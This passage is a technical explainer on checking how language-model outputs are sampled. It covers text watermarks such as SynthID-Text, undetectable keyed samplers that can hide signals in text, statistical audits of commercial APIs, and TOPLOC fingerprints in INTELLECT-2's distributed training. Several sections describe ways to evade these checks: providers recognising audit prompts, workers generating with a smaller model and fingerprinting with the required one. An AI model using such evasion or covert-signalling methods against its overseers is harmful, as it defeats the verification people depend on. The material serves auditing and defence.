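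Anthropic fixed the fault permanently by switching to an exact top-k operation and carrying out some further steps in 32-bit precision. Its engineers had found that the exact version was no longer prohibitively slow, and they accepted a small loss of efficiency. The fix may slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are kept, so Anthropic suggested in its postmortem that some customers may want to retune top-p. The company also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems.

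The top-k fault did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, so two customers could have requested the same model with the same settings and received tokens from different distributions. A fingerprint of the forward pass would probably have shown nothing wrong in either case. Karvonen and colleagues cite the incident as a reason for checking the tokens themselves, and test their own method on simulated bugs.

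### A random draw steered by a key

Google changed its sampler to watermark text. The watermark, SynthID-Text, is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that a person with the right key can recognise. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in October 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

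Aaronson's version is simpler. It uses Gumbel-max sampling, but the random numbers $u_i$ come from a pseudorandom function (PRF), a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Its inputs are the preceding few tokens and the candidate token. A detector with the key can recompute the number for every token in a finished text. In ordinary text these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In watermarked text they tend to be closer to 1, because the sampler is more likely to choose a token with a large $u_i$.

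SynthID-Text uses a knockout tournament instead. *MirrorMark* (2026), which presents another watermark, describes the steps, given here with values of 0 and 1 for simplicity:

1. The sampler computes a seed from the secret key and the last few tokens.
2. For each of $L$ rounds, a PRF uses this seed to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, with equal chance.
3. The sampler draws $2^L$ candidates from the model's ordinary distribution. The same token can appear many times.
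4. The candidates meet in random pairs, and the one with the higher first-round value wins. A fair coin settles ties.
5. The winners meet in new pairs, now with their second-round values, and so on until one token is left.

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses 31 rounds and the four preceding tokens. A literal tournament of that size would need more than two billion candidates for every token of text, so the sampler computes the winner's distribution directly. Let $p_w$ be the probability of token $w$ before a round, $g_w$ its value in that round, and $r$ the total probability of all tokens with the value 1. After the round, the probability is

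$$p_w' = p_w\,(1 + g_w - r)$$

A token with the value 0 can win only if its opponent also has the value 0, and the opponent has that value with probability $1-r$. A token with the value 1 beats every token with the value 0 and wins half its ties, so its factor is $2-r$.

Here are two rounds for the three-token example at temperature 1.

| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
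| Values in round 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 0.443 | 0.408 | 0.150 |
| Values in round 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 0.262 | 0.649 | 0.089 |

With this key and these preceding tokens, B rises from 24% to 65%. A token that the model gives a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever its values, so the watermark has no effect where only one continuation makes sense. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where "Mathematica" has to follow "Principia".

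The detector later recognises the text by recomputing each token's values and counting how many are 1. A passage of 200 tokens with 31 rounds has 6,200 values. Ordinary text should have about 3,100 ones, with a standard deviation of 39. If the watermark raises the share of ones to 52%, the count becomes 3,224, about three standard deviations above the 3,100 expected. Short passages give much weaker evidence.

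Google released an open-source version of the watermark in 2024. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes it as a logits processor, code that adjusts the tokens' scores before one is drawn. The watermark is applied after top-k and top-p, according to Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*, so it cannot restore a token those filters removed.

### What "no distortion" means

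The watermark's main guarantee is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average, a theorem restated in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026). In the first round, each value $g_w$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 1/2. The average of $r$ is also 1/2, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the average of the factor $1 + g_w - r$ is 1. The values in different rounds are independent, so the same argument applies to every later round.

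This average is taken over all possible seeds. A provider that keeps one key gets the same seed whenever the same few tokens come before, so B would have a 65% probability there every time. This would make separate responses more alike than they should be. The design therefore includes repeated context masking, which turns the watermark off when the same few preceding tokens come up again. Another theorem extends the guarantee to a series of responses generated with this masking.

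The guarantee also holds only if nobody chose the key for its effects. If two shoe brands are equally likely after some set of preceding tokens, 31 rounds will usually push nearly all the probability onto one of them, and the key determines which. Given ten such sets of tokens, about one key in 1,024 would favour the first brand after all of them. A provider could find such a key by trying many, as in seed grinding. There is no sign that Google or Anthropic has done this, but a proof about the average key does not rule it out.

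### The live test in Gemini, and use since 2024

Google tested the watermark on real users by sending their prompts at random to either the watermarked or the ordinary model, as Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* describes. The researchers then compared how often users gave each version a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, across about 20 million responses according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The ratings showed no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic's account of the experiment. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

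This is good evidence that the watermark did not make Gemini's answers noticeably worse. It is much weaker evidence that the watermark left the distribution of answers unchanged, since a sampler that mildly favoured one shoe brand would hardly affect how often users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down.

Keyed sampling has spread well beyond Gemini since the 2024 experiment, largely because of European law. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. Google confirmed in July that it had signed the accompanying code of practice, according to *IA générative* (Belfiore, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic also signed, and puts the number of signatories at around 190. OpenAI set out its own phased approach in October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

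Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry it, from Claude Opus 3 to the current Claude Fable 5.2, and says the watermark applies worldwide, including to customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On some older models, such as Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

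Anthropic says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness and has no practical effect on content, but most customers cannot check this. The company offers its detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some enterprises with legal duties of their own. Even a detector shows only that a text fits the key, not how the provider chose the key or what else the sampler did.

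### Why outputs alone cannot certify a random draw

Customers cannot, in general, detect a keyed sampler by collecting many responses and testing them statistically. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Christ, Gunn and Zamir constructed a keyed sampler whose output no efficient observer without the key can distinguish from true sampling, provided that the text contains enough entropy.

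Entropy here measures how much chance went into a particular text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) defines a text's empirical entropy as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the text. This is roughly the number of random bits needed to draw it. A token with a probability of 1/2 contributes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 contributes about 0.014.

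The definition of "undetectable" is strict. Let $D$ be any test that can send prompts to a service, read the responses and finally return 1 or 0. Then

$$\left|\Pr[D = 1 \text{ with true sampling}] - \Pr[D = 1 \text{ with keyed sampling}]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) states the condition for every prompt and every polynomial-time test, including tests that can use the model for comparison.

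The construction samples the opening of a response with ordinary random numbers. Once the opening has accumulated enough entropy, say 128 bits, the sampler feeds it into a PRF along with the secret key and uses the outputs as the random numbers for the remaining draws. Any particular opening has a probability of at most $2^{-128}$. Even among a billion responses, the chance that two share an opening is below one in $10^{20}$, so the PRF practically never receives the same input twice. If a prompt forces the model to repeat fixed words, the response never reaches the entropy threshold, and the sampler uses ordinary random numbers throughout.

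The proof is by contradiction, and *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) gives it for a related scheme that uses inverse-CDF sampling. If an observer could tell the keyed sampler from one that uses truly random numbers, anyone could use that observer to tell the PRF's outputs from random numbers. A secure PRF makes this infeasible by definition. The result depends on this cryptographic assumption and does not cover an observer with unlimited computing power. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a scheme in which anyone with a published key can detect the mark. Without that key, the text is indistinguishable from ordinary output.

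No practical test of the outputs alone can therefore certify that a provider's draws were random, because a provider using the undetectable sampler would pass any such test about as often as an honest one. A provider that does not need to recognise its text later can do the same with an ordinary seeded sampler. If it uses a cryptographic generator and a fresh secret seed for each response, the numbers look random to everyone else. Christ, Gunn and Zamir added a way to recognise the text afterwards without a record of each seed.

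An undetectable sampler cannot make a shoe brand noticeably more common across many responses, because counting brands is an efficient test (though a customer of a closed model may not know what count to expect from an honest sampler). It can still hide information in the text. *Let Watermarks Speak* describes a way to embed a signal of 0 or 1, and a provider could use such signals to mark individual users' text or to send messages to someone else who holds the key.

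### Queries that expose a keyed sampler

Many practical watermarks fall well short of this ideal because they compute their random numbers from a few preceding tokens, or from a key sequence that eventually repeats. A customer can write prompts that reveal the repetition. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents three tests based on this principle, in which the tester controls only the prompt and sees only the text.

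The first test is for red-green watermarks, which use the key and the preceding tokens to pick a set of "green" tokens and add a fixed bias to their logits. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought", followed by a repeated digit, with a random word from a list of four fruits. The tester tries 10 different openings with 9 different digits and collects 100 answers for each combination. Changing the digit changes which fruits are green, but the opening lies too far back to affect this. An unmarked model may choose some fruits more often than others, but this should not depend strongly on the digit. The tester checks whether the fruit's odds shift with the digit consistently across openings, then shuffles the data 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce a pattern this clear.

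Another family of schemes takes its random numbers from a long fixed key sequence and starts each response at a random place in it. If the sequence has $n_{\text{key}}$ starting points, one prompt can produce at most that many different responses. After $n$ requests, the expected number of distinct responses is

$$n_{\text{key}}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n_{\text{key}}}\right)^{n}\right)$$

The tester sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and compares the first 50 tokens of each answer. A model without a watermark should give 1,000 different answers. A watermark key with 256 starting points would give about 251, and one with 2,048 would give about 791.

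The third test detects watermarking schemes that keep a cache of the contexts they have already used and sample normally when one comes up again, much like the masking in SynthID-Text. The tester asks the model to repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. Repeating the request immediately gives the model's preference without the watermark, because the string is now in the cache, while repeating it after the cache has emptied gives the watermarked preference. A difference between the two, measured with 75 answers each, reveals the watermark.

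Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open-weight models, with and without watermarks. Each test gave a positive result only for the watermark family it was designed to find, judging by the median of 100 repetitions. At OpenAI's GPT-4o prices, they estimate that the red-green test costs under $3 on average, the key-sequence test under 30 cents and the cache test under 10 cents. They also report that their approach extends to SynthID-Text, which Google released after the first version of their work. This is plausible given how the tournament works, because if four repeated tokens always move B from 24% to 65%, a hundred answers are more than enough to detect the change.

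They then ran the tests on three commercial services of the time, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found no significant results. The lowest p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme without a watermark) was 0.135, for Claude 3 on the cache test. The researchers rightly draw no conclusion about whether those services had a watermark, since the tests cover only certain families of watermark and have no theoretical guarantee of detecting even those. Running the tests on current Claude models would be a useful trial, because Anthropic has now announced which kind of watermark Claude uses and the results could be checked against it.

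Only a positive result is therefore informative. Gloaguen and colleagues regard the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir as not yet practical for watermarking, but they built a rough variant of Aaronson's method that borrows that scheme's idea of waiting for entropy. The variant was harder to detect, but its watermark was weaker. The weaker watermark would matter little to a provider that wanted only to control the draw and did not need to recognise the text afterwards.

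## What a customer can detect by testing an API from outside

A customer usually sends a temperature and a top-p value along with the prompt, but nothing in the reply proves that the provider applied them. The reply contains text and sometimes log probabilities, which only a fraction of public endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) return, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Two Amazon Bedrock endpoints also hid the reasoning text, so a customer could not see the first token the model produced. Many endpoints behave differently at exactly temperature 0 than at very low temperatures, and Chauvin and colleagues suspect that providers handle 0 with special code.

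A customer can only test an API statistically, by sending each prompt many times, counting the answers, and comparing the counts with what the advertised model and settings should produce.

### Estimating the settings from repeated answers

Temperature leaves a simple trace in the odds between two tokens. If their logits are $z_A$ and $z_B$, then

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{z_A - z_B}{T}$$

In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the log odds of A against B are 1 at temperature 1 and 2 at temperature 0.5. Without knowing the weights, a customer can therefore request both temperatures and check whether the log odds double. With 1,000 answers at each temperature, the two estimates have standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.10.

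This check tests only the ratio between the two temperatures. A provider that secretly multiplied every requested temperature by 0.8 would produce log odds of 1.25 and 2.5, which also double. Because the probabilities depend on the logits and the temperature only through $z/T$, an honest provider whose model has logits 1.25 times as large would produce the same results. If the model is closed, the customer cannot distinguish the two cases. A hidden logit bias also passes the check if the provider adds it before dividing by the temperature, as vLLM does. If the provider adds it afterwards, the log odds no longer double.

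Customers of open-weight models can do much better because they can compute the logits themselves. A lower temperature raises the average logit of the sampled tokens. In the example it is 1.58 at temperature 1 and 1.85 at temperature 0.5. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the temperature is the one at which the predicted average equals the observed one. If $V$ is the variance of the logit among sampled tokens and $n$ the number of draws, the standard error of the estimated $1/T$ is about

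$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nV}}$$

Here $V$ is 0.42 at temperature 1, so with 1,000 draws a customer could narrow a true temperature of 1 to between roughly 0.91 and 1.11. This assumes that the provider runs the right model. A provider running a cheaper model could tune its temperature until a single average like this one matched the right model's.

A customer can detect a top-k or top-p filter by looking for plausible answers that never appear. If a model picks evenly among 100 single-token answers, a top-k of 40 allows 40 of them and a top-p of 0.9 allows 90. If it picks evenly among 50, the same filters allow 40 and 45. A customer can therefore tell the two filters apart by comparing two prompts with different numbers of plausible answers.

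Real models pick random numbers very unevenly. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked Qwen3-8B for a random integer from 1 to 100, on their own machine and through a commercial gateway (a service that passes requests on to many companies' models). The local copy gave only 3 different numbers in 120 tries, while the gateway gave 24 in 100. The local copy had both more coarsely rounded weights and a top-k filter, so we can't tell from the counts which of the two caused the difference. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the counts were nearly the same, at 16 and 17.

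A mild filter is hard to detect by counting distinct answers. A top-p of 0.99 removes only the least likely tokens, which together hold at most 1% of the probability and may number in the thousands. Someone with the weights can instead add up the probability of those tokens at each position. If the total is 1% every time, an unfiltered sampler has about a 5% chance of generating 300 tokens without picking any of them.

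### Comparing an API with a trusted copy

Two-sample tests do not estimate any particular setting. They check whether two collections of answers could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, which can be a local copy of an open model or the same API at an earlier date. They then count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are reference answers, $w$ and $w'$ are API answers, and $k$ is the number of matching positions, the distance for a prompt is

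$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,w)]$$

Suppose each answer is a single token from the three-token example, with the reference at temperature 1 and the API secretly at 0.5. Two reference answers match 51% of the time, two API answers match 77% of the time, and a reference answer matches an API answer 61% of the time. The distance is 0.51 + 0.77 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.06, whereas two identical distributions would give 0. To judge whether an observed distance is too large to be chance, the auditor recomputes it many times, either drawing both collections of answers from the reference or shuffling the observed answers between the two collections.

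Expanding the formula shows that the distance is the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference in how often the two distributions produce that token at that position. It therefore does not measure how tokens combine. For example, the distance is zero between an API that answers "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, and one that chooses the colour and the vehicle independently with equal odds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance can be zero for different distributions, but they prefer it because tests that can eventually find any difference need many more samples.

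Their simulations used 25 prompts, each with a snippet of Wikipedia for the model to continue by up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Most of the simulated changes were to the model, such as coarser weights or fine-tuning. One changed the sampler by adding a red-green watermark with a bias of 2.5, and the test detected it well. But such a bias multiplies a token's odds by about 12, so this result is weak evidence that the test would detect subtler changes.

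In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, although the researchers had explicitly requested temperature 1. In one published example, three answers from the reference model continue the description of a book in quite different ways, while all three from Perplexity give the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988. The researchers conclude that Perplexity was probably serving a distribution with lower entropy, and they list wrongly implemented decoding settings among the possible causes of a mismatch. A lower temperature or a tighter filter would produce this pattern, but fine-tuning could too, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

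*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), needs only one API answer per prompt, which makes the audit harder for a provider to notice. It works as follows:

1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations, sends each to the API once, and generates 100 answers to each with a local copy of the model.
2. The local model ranks all possible tokens at each position, from the most likely down. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.
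3. The auditor finds where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores for the same prompt, as a fraction $r$ between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
4. If the two distributions are the same, the 100 fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the $n$ fractions numbered in order of size, from $r_1$ (the smallest) to $r_n$ (the largest), it is

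$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_j - \frac{j - 1/2}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

A large value means the fractions are bunched together. A change of temperature should bunch them in a predictable way, because it keeps the tokens in the same order but changes how often the sampler picks lower-ranked ones. In the three-token example, the average log-rank is 0.27 at temperature 1 and 0.10 at temperature 0.5, so an API whose temperature is too low would produce too many fractions near 0. A provider with a sharper model would produce the same pattern.

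The main experiments use the same decoding settings on both sides, so their results mostly measure how well the test detects changes in the model or prompt. Zhu and colleagues simulate a provider that sends some share of requests to a substitute and average the test's power over all shares from 0 to 1. This average was 0.39 to 0.64 when the substitute had 4-bit weights, but at most 0.13 with 8-bit weights. It was at least 0.86 when the provider added a hidden prompt that weakened the model's safeguards.

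They also found a false alarm in the earlier test, which rejected Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Differences between engines could cause false alarms in either test. For example, an auditor whose engine applies temperature and top-p in a different order from the provider's may flag an honest service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test of Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that passing the test does not certify faithful serving, because it checks equality only on the evaluated samples.

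### How many samples a temperature change takes

IRIS, an audit by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, uses only the text an endpoint returns. The auditor asks for random digits, coin flips or strings of bits, and a classifier identifies the model from the biases in the answers. The method can also estimate what share of requests a gateway sends to a cheaper substitute. It does not cover temperature and other decoding changes, because these bring a gateway no extra profit when it bills by the token.

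This is reasonable for a gateway that wants to save on computing, but too broad for decoding in general. A gateway that bills by the token would earn more if it biased decoding against the token that ends a response, because answers would be longer. Providers may also have reasons other than profit, and faults like the one at Anthropic are unintentional.

Zhang and colleagues also give a statistical reason to ignore temperature, which is that small changes are hard to detect. Write $\beta = 1/T$ and let $\Delta\beta$ be the change in it. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{\beta z_i}$, and for a small change the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

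$$\frac{1}{2}(\Delta\beta)^2\,V$$

The evidence in each draw is therefore proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change quadruples the number of draws needed.

This can be turned into sample sizes using the average logit from before. The change shifts that average by about $V\Delta\beta$, while its standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$. To detect the shift 90% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, the shift must be about 2.93 standard errors, which gives

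$$n \approx \frac{8.6}{V\,(\Delta\beta)^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues put $V$ between 1 and 5 for plausible next-token distributions near temperature 1. The table gives the approximate number of draws for an auditor who knows the logits.

| Temperature changes from 1 to | Draws if V = 1 | Draws if V = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 690 | 140 |
| 0.95 | 3,100 | 620 |
| 0.99 | 84,000 | 17,000 |

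An auditor who sees only text does worse. With 80 answers per audit, IRIS flagged a moderate temperature change in the same model in 8% of audits, a large one in 30%, a switch to temperature 0 in 60%, and a different model in 78%. The formula does not apply at temperature 0, where the model keeps giving the same answer. In one test, Llama 4 gave the same 16-bit string 80 times in a row.

The paper contrasts this with a change of model, which it says can supply "first-order evidence", but the contrast seems overstated. A small change to the logits in any direction produces a KL divergence that shrinks with the square of the change, and Chauvin and colleagues find the same inverse-square rule for small changes to a model's weights. A substitute model is easier to detect mainly because its logits usually differ a lot from the original's.

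An auditor who has the model's weights also needs fewer requests than the table lists. IRIS counts requests, but an auditor who can compute the logits can use every token of an answer, since each token is a fresh draw given the text before it. Many tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain and carry little information. Even if $V$ averages only 0.2, though, detecting a temperature change from 1 to 0.9 takes about 3,500 tokens, or seven answers of 500 tokens each. For open-weight models, a wrong temperature should take few requests to detect as long as the rest of the setup is known.

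IRIS can still detect a difference in sampling without identifying the sampler as the cause. In a test on OpenRouter, a large gateway, Zhang and colleagues compared different providers of the same open model and distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to the precision of the weights and to low-level code. Two providers of Mistral's Nemo model were almost perfectly distinguishable even though both advertised the same 8-bit format. The requests specified temperature 1 and top-p 1, but a provider that applied its own top-k or ignored one of these settings could also have caused such differences.

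### Watching inputs where two tokens tie

A customer can compare an API's current outputs with its earlier ones instead of with those of a trusted copy. B3IT, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, does this cheaply with "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

Suppose only two tokens matter and the first token's logit exceeds the second's by $d$. At temperature $T$, the first token has probability $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. If $T$ is 0.0001 and the gap is 1, the first token is practically certain, and raising the gap to 1.001 has no visible effect. If the gap is 0, each token appears half the time, and raising it by the same 0.001 makes the first token appear more than 99.99% of the time. When the logits are tied, the probability changes with the gap at a rate of $1/(4T)$, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0.

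Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to limited numerical precision and small variations between runs. To find ties, they sent very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. They searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one of these border inputs on 76% of endpoints, or 78% when they included endpoints where they had to pay for some reasoning tokens.

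For monitoring, they record 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later send each input three more times. If an input still produces a two-way tie, its three new answers have a 1 in 4 chance of agreeing, and the chance of this happening for all five inputs is about 1 in 1,000. In tests on small open models, the method scored 0.9 at telling deliberately changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks at this level would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Gao and colleagues' test, run at temperature 0, scored 0.88 at a cost of $67.

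The live trial checked 53 endpoints from an earlier selection, once a day for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The causes of the other seven are less clear.

B3IT cannot distinguish a changed sampler from a changed model. Adding a logit bias of 0.001 to one of the tied tokens has the same effect as changing the weights in a way that raises that token's logit by 0.001. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate the two, since their goal is to detect any change, whatever its cause. The method also misses some changes in the sampler. It sends all its requests at temperature 0, where top-k and top-p normally have no effect, so a provider could serve the wrong temperature to everyone who asks for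 0.7 without changing the responses to the border inputs.

It could also raise an alarm when a provider makes an improvement, such as adopting routines that give the same result whatever the batch size. Some border inputs would then get the same answer every time, even though the weights and settings had not changed.

In every test in this section, a customer cannot tell from the text alone whether the model or the sampler changed, because a sampler that corrects the logits at each position can reproduce the output of any model with the same vocabulary. An undetectable keyed sampler would also pass these tests.

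### Providers that recognise a test

A provider that recognises an audit can serve the auditor's requests honestly and treat other customers differently. Gao and colleagues' test repeats each prompt about ten times, which is easy to notice. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by sending ordinary prompts once each, but they have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works.

Requests for random digits are also easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that caught all 13 obvious requests and three of four reworded ones. They then asked for the random bits inside an imitation device log, and a filter that searched the answers for bare strings of bits missed every one. Eight such answers were still enough to tell five commercial models apart. They consider the main unsolved threat to be a provider that recognises the meaning of a request, whatever its wording.

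Decoding changes make detection easier to evade, because a provider needs no second model and can switch a bias on only for particular topics. If a provider adds 2 to the logit of one of two equally likely shoe brands, that brand's share rises to 88%, and a customer who knows the brands should be equally likely needs only about 11 answers to detect the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the share is 52.5% and the customer needs about 3,400 answers. Both sample sizes assume that the customer asks about running shoes. If the bias applied only when the model was choosing a shoe brand, testing thousands of Wikipedia continuations would not reveal it.

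## INTELLECT-2: checking the tokens of untrusted workers

A verifier that holds the model's weights, knows the required settings and can read every response can check sampling much more easily than an API customer can. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models on computers around the world, had these advantages in 2025 when it trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. But it also had to accept text from strangers, because anyone with suitable hardware could join as a worker and generate responses for the model to learn from.

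The training used reinforcement learning on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. In each round, workers used a recent version of the model to write 16 responses to each of 256 problems. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, minus a penalty for missing the length requested in the prompt. Prime Intellect's own machines then adjusted the weights to favour high-scoring responses. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training machines.

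Workers earned rewards for valid batches, so a dishonest worker could gain by using a smaller model, cutting responses short or choosing easy problems. Trusted machines called validators checked a random sample of the submitted files. If a file failed, Prime Intellect rejected it, penalised the worker and removed them from the pool. Random checks can deter cheating even when they cover few files. For example, if validators checked one file in ten and caught every dishonest file they checked, a worker would have only a 12% chance of getting 20 dishonest files through.

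### How TOPLOC fingerprints the forward pass

The main check was a fingerprint from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025). The worker records the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer for every 32 new tokens, because rounding differences between machines affect large values least. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale) matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

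Listing each value with its position would take 6 bytes per value. TOPLOC saves space by sending a polynomial that passes through all the points. Suppose the three largest activations are 3, 5 and 2, at positions 12, 35 and 70. Dividing these positions by 11 leaves the remainders 1, 2 and 4. In arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 11, exactly one polynomial of degree two or less goes through (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 2):

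$$P(x) = 6 + 8x^2 \pmod{11}$$

The worker sends the coefficients 6, 0 and 8, and the divisor 11. To look up position 35, the verifier sets $x$ to 2 and gets 38, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. The real scheme has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each and searches for a divisor that gives every position a different remainder. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, while the full hidden layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 8,192 bytes per token.

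The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass, finds its own 128 largest values, and evaluates the worker's polynomial at their positions. If one of these positions was not on the worker's list, the polynomial returns a meaningless number, which usually counts as a mismatch. The verifier rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. The table shows the exponent mismatches that Ong and colleagues measured on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

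| Difference between worker and verifier | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics processors | at most 20 |
| Low-level routines | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

With these thresholds, the method produced no false positives or false negatives. But most of the dishonest cases involved large changes, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit computation. Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects models with more coarsely rounded weights, but Karvonen and colleagues say its single fixed threshold fails at this. The fingerprints seem to contain enough information to detect such models, since Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly after fitting a classifier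 to each model's fingerprints.

INTELLECT-2's weights changed slightly every round, and each new version was a 62-gigabyte download that took 14 minutes on average. A worker could save that time by continuing to use the previous version, and TOPLOC might not detect such a small difference. The harm would probably be small, because the researchers had found in smaller experiments that training still worked with responses from a model up to four steps old.

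### Writing with one model and fingerprinting with another

Like other fingerprints of the forward pass, TOPLOC accepts a response that a small model wrote if the worker then runs the required model once over the finished text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this attack and leave it out of scope.

The attack takes less compute because the check is efficient. Jaghouar and colleagues put validation at up to 100 times the speed of generation, and a cheating worker gets the same speed-up because the worker's pass is the same computation as the validator's. If the small model needs a tenth of the compute, the attack could take as little as 11% of the compute of honest work, with 10% for generation and 1% for the pass.

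Workers have tried this in practice. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar training system in which paid outside workers sent a fingerprint of the hidden layer with every response. Early in the deployment, some workers wrote responses with a smaller model and used the correct model only to compute the fingerprint. Others edited the first few tokens of a response to insert a shortcut or the answer itself. The model then didn't need to work through the problem, and its responses became much shorter.

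### The test on the chosen tokens

INTELLECT-2's validators also checked the probability that the required model gave to each token in the response, to catch text from another model. Jaghouar and colleagues expect these probabilities to cluster near 1, with fewer towards 0, when the required model generated the response. Text from a smaller model should produce a second cluster near 0, because a smaller model sometimes picks tokens to which the required model gives a very low probability.

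Suppose the required model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at each of 100 positions, while the small model gives them 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. The table shows the expected count of each token.

| Token | Probability under the required model | Honest worker | Worker using the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 0.09 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 20 |

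A validator could flag any response with more than five Cs. This rule would wrongly flag an honest worker about once in 1,900 responses and miss the dishonest one about once in 50,000. It works well because the two models give C very different probabilities. A worker using a small model trained to imitate the large one would be harder to catch.

The right threshold depends on the text. If the required model's choice is spread evenly over 100 tokens, an honest worker produces a probability of 0.01 every time. In general, at temperature 1 and without filters, the chance that an honest draw has a probability below some level $\varepsilon$ is

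$$\Pr[p(y) < \varepsilon] = \sum_{i\,:\,p_i < \varepsilon} p_i$$

A validator can compute this sum at every position and compare the total with the number of unlikely tokens it finds. Jaghouar and colleagues instead describe their test by the shape of the histogram and give no threshold or detection rate.

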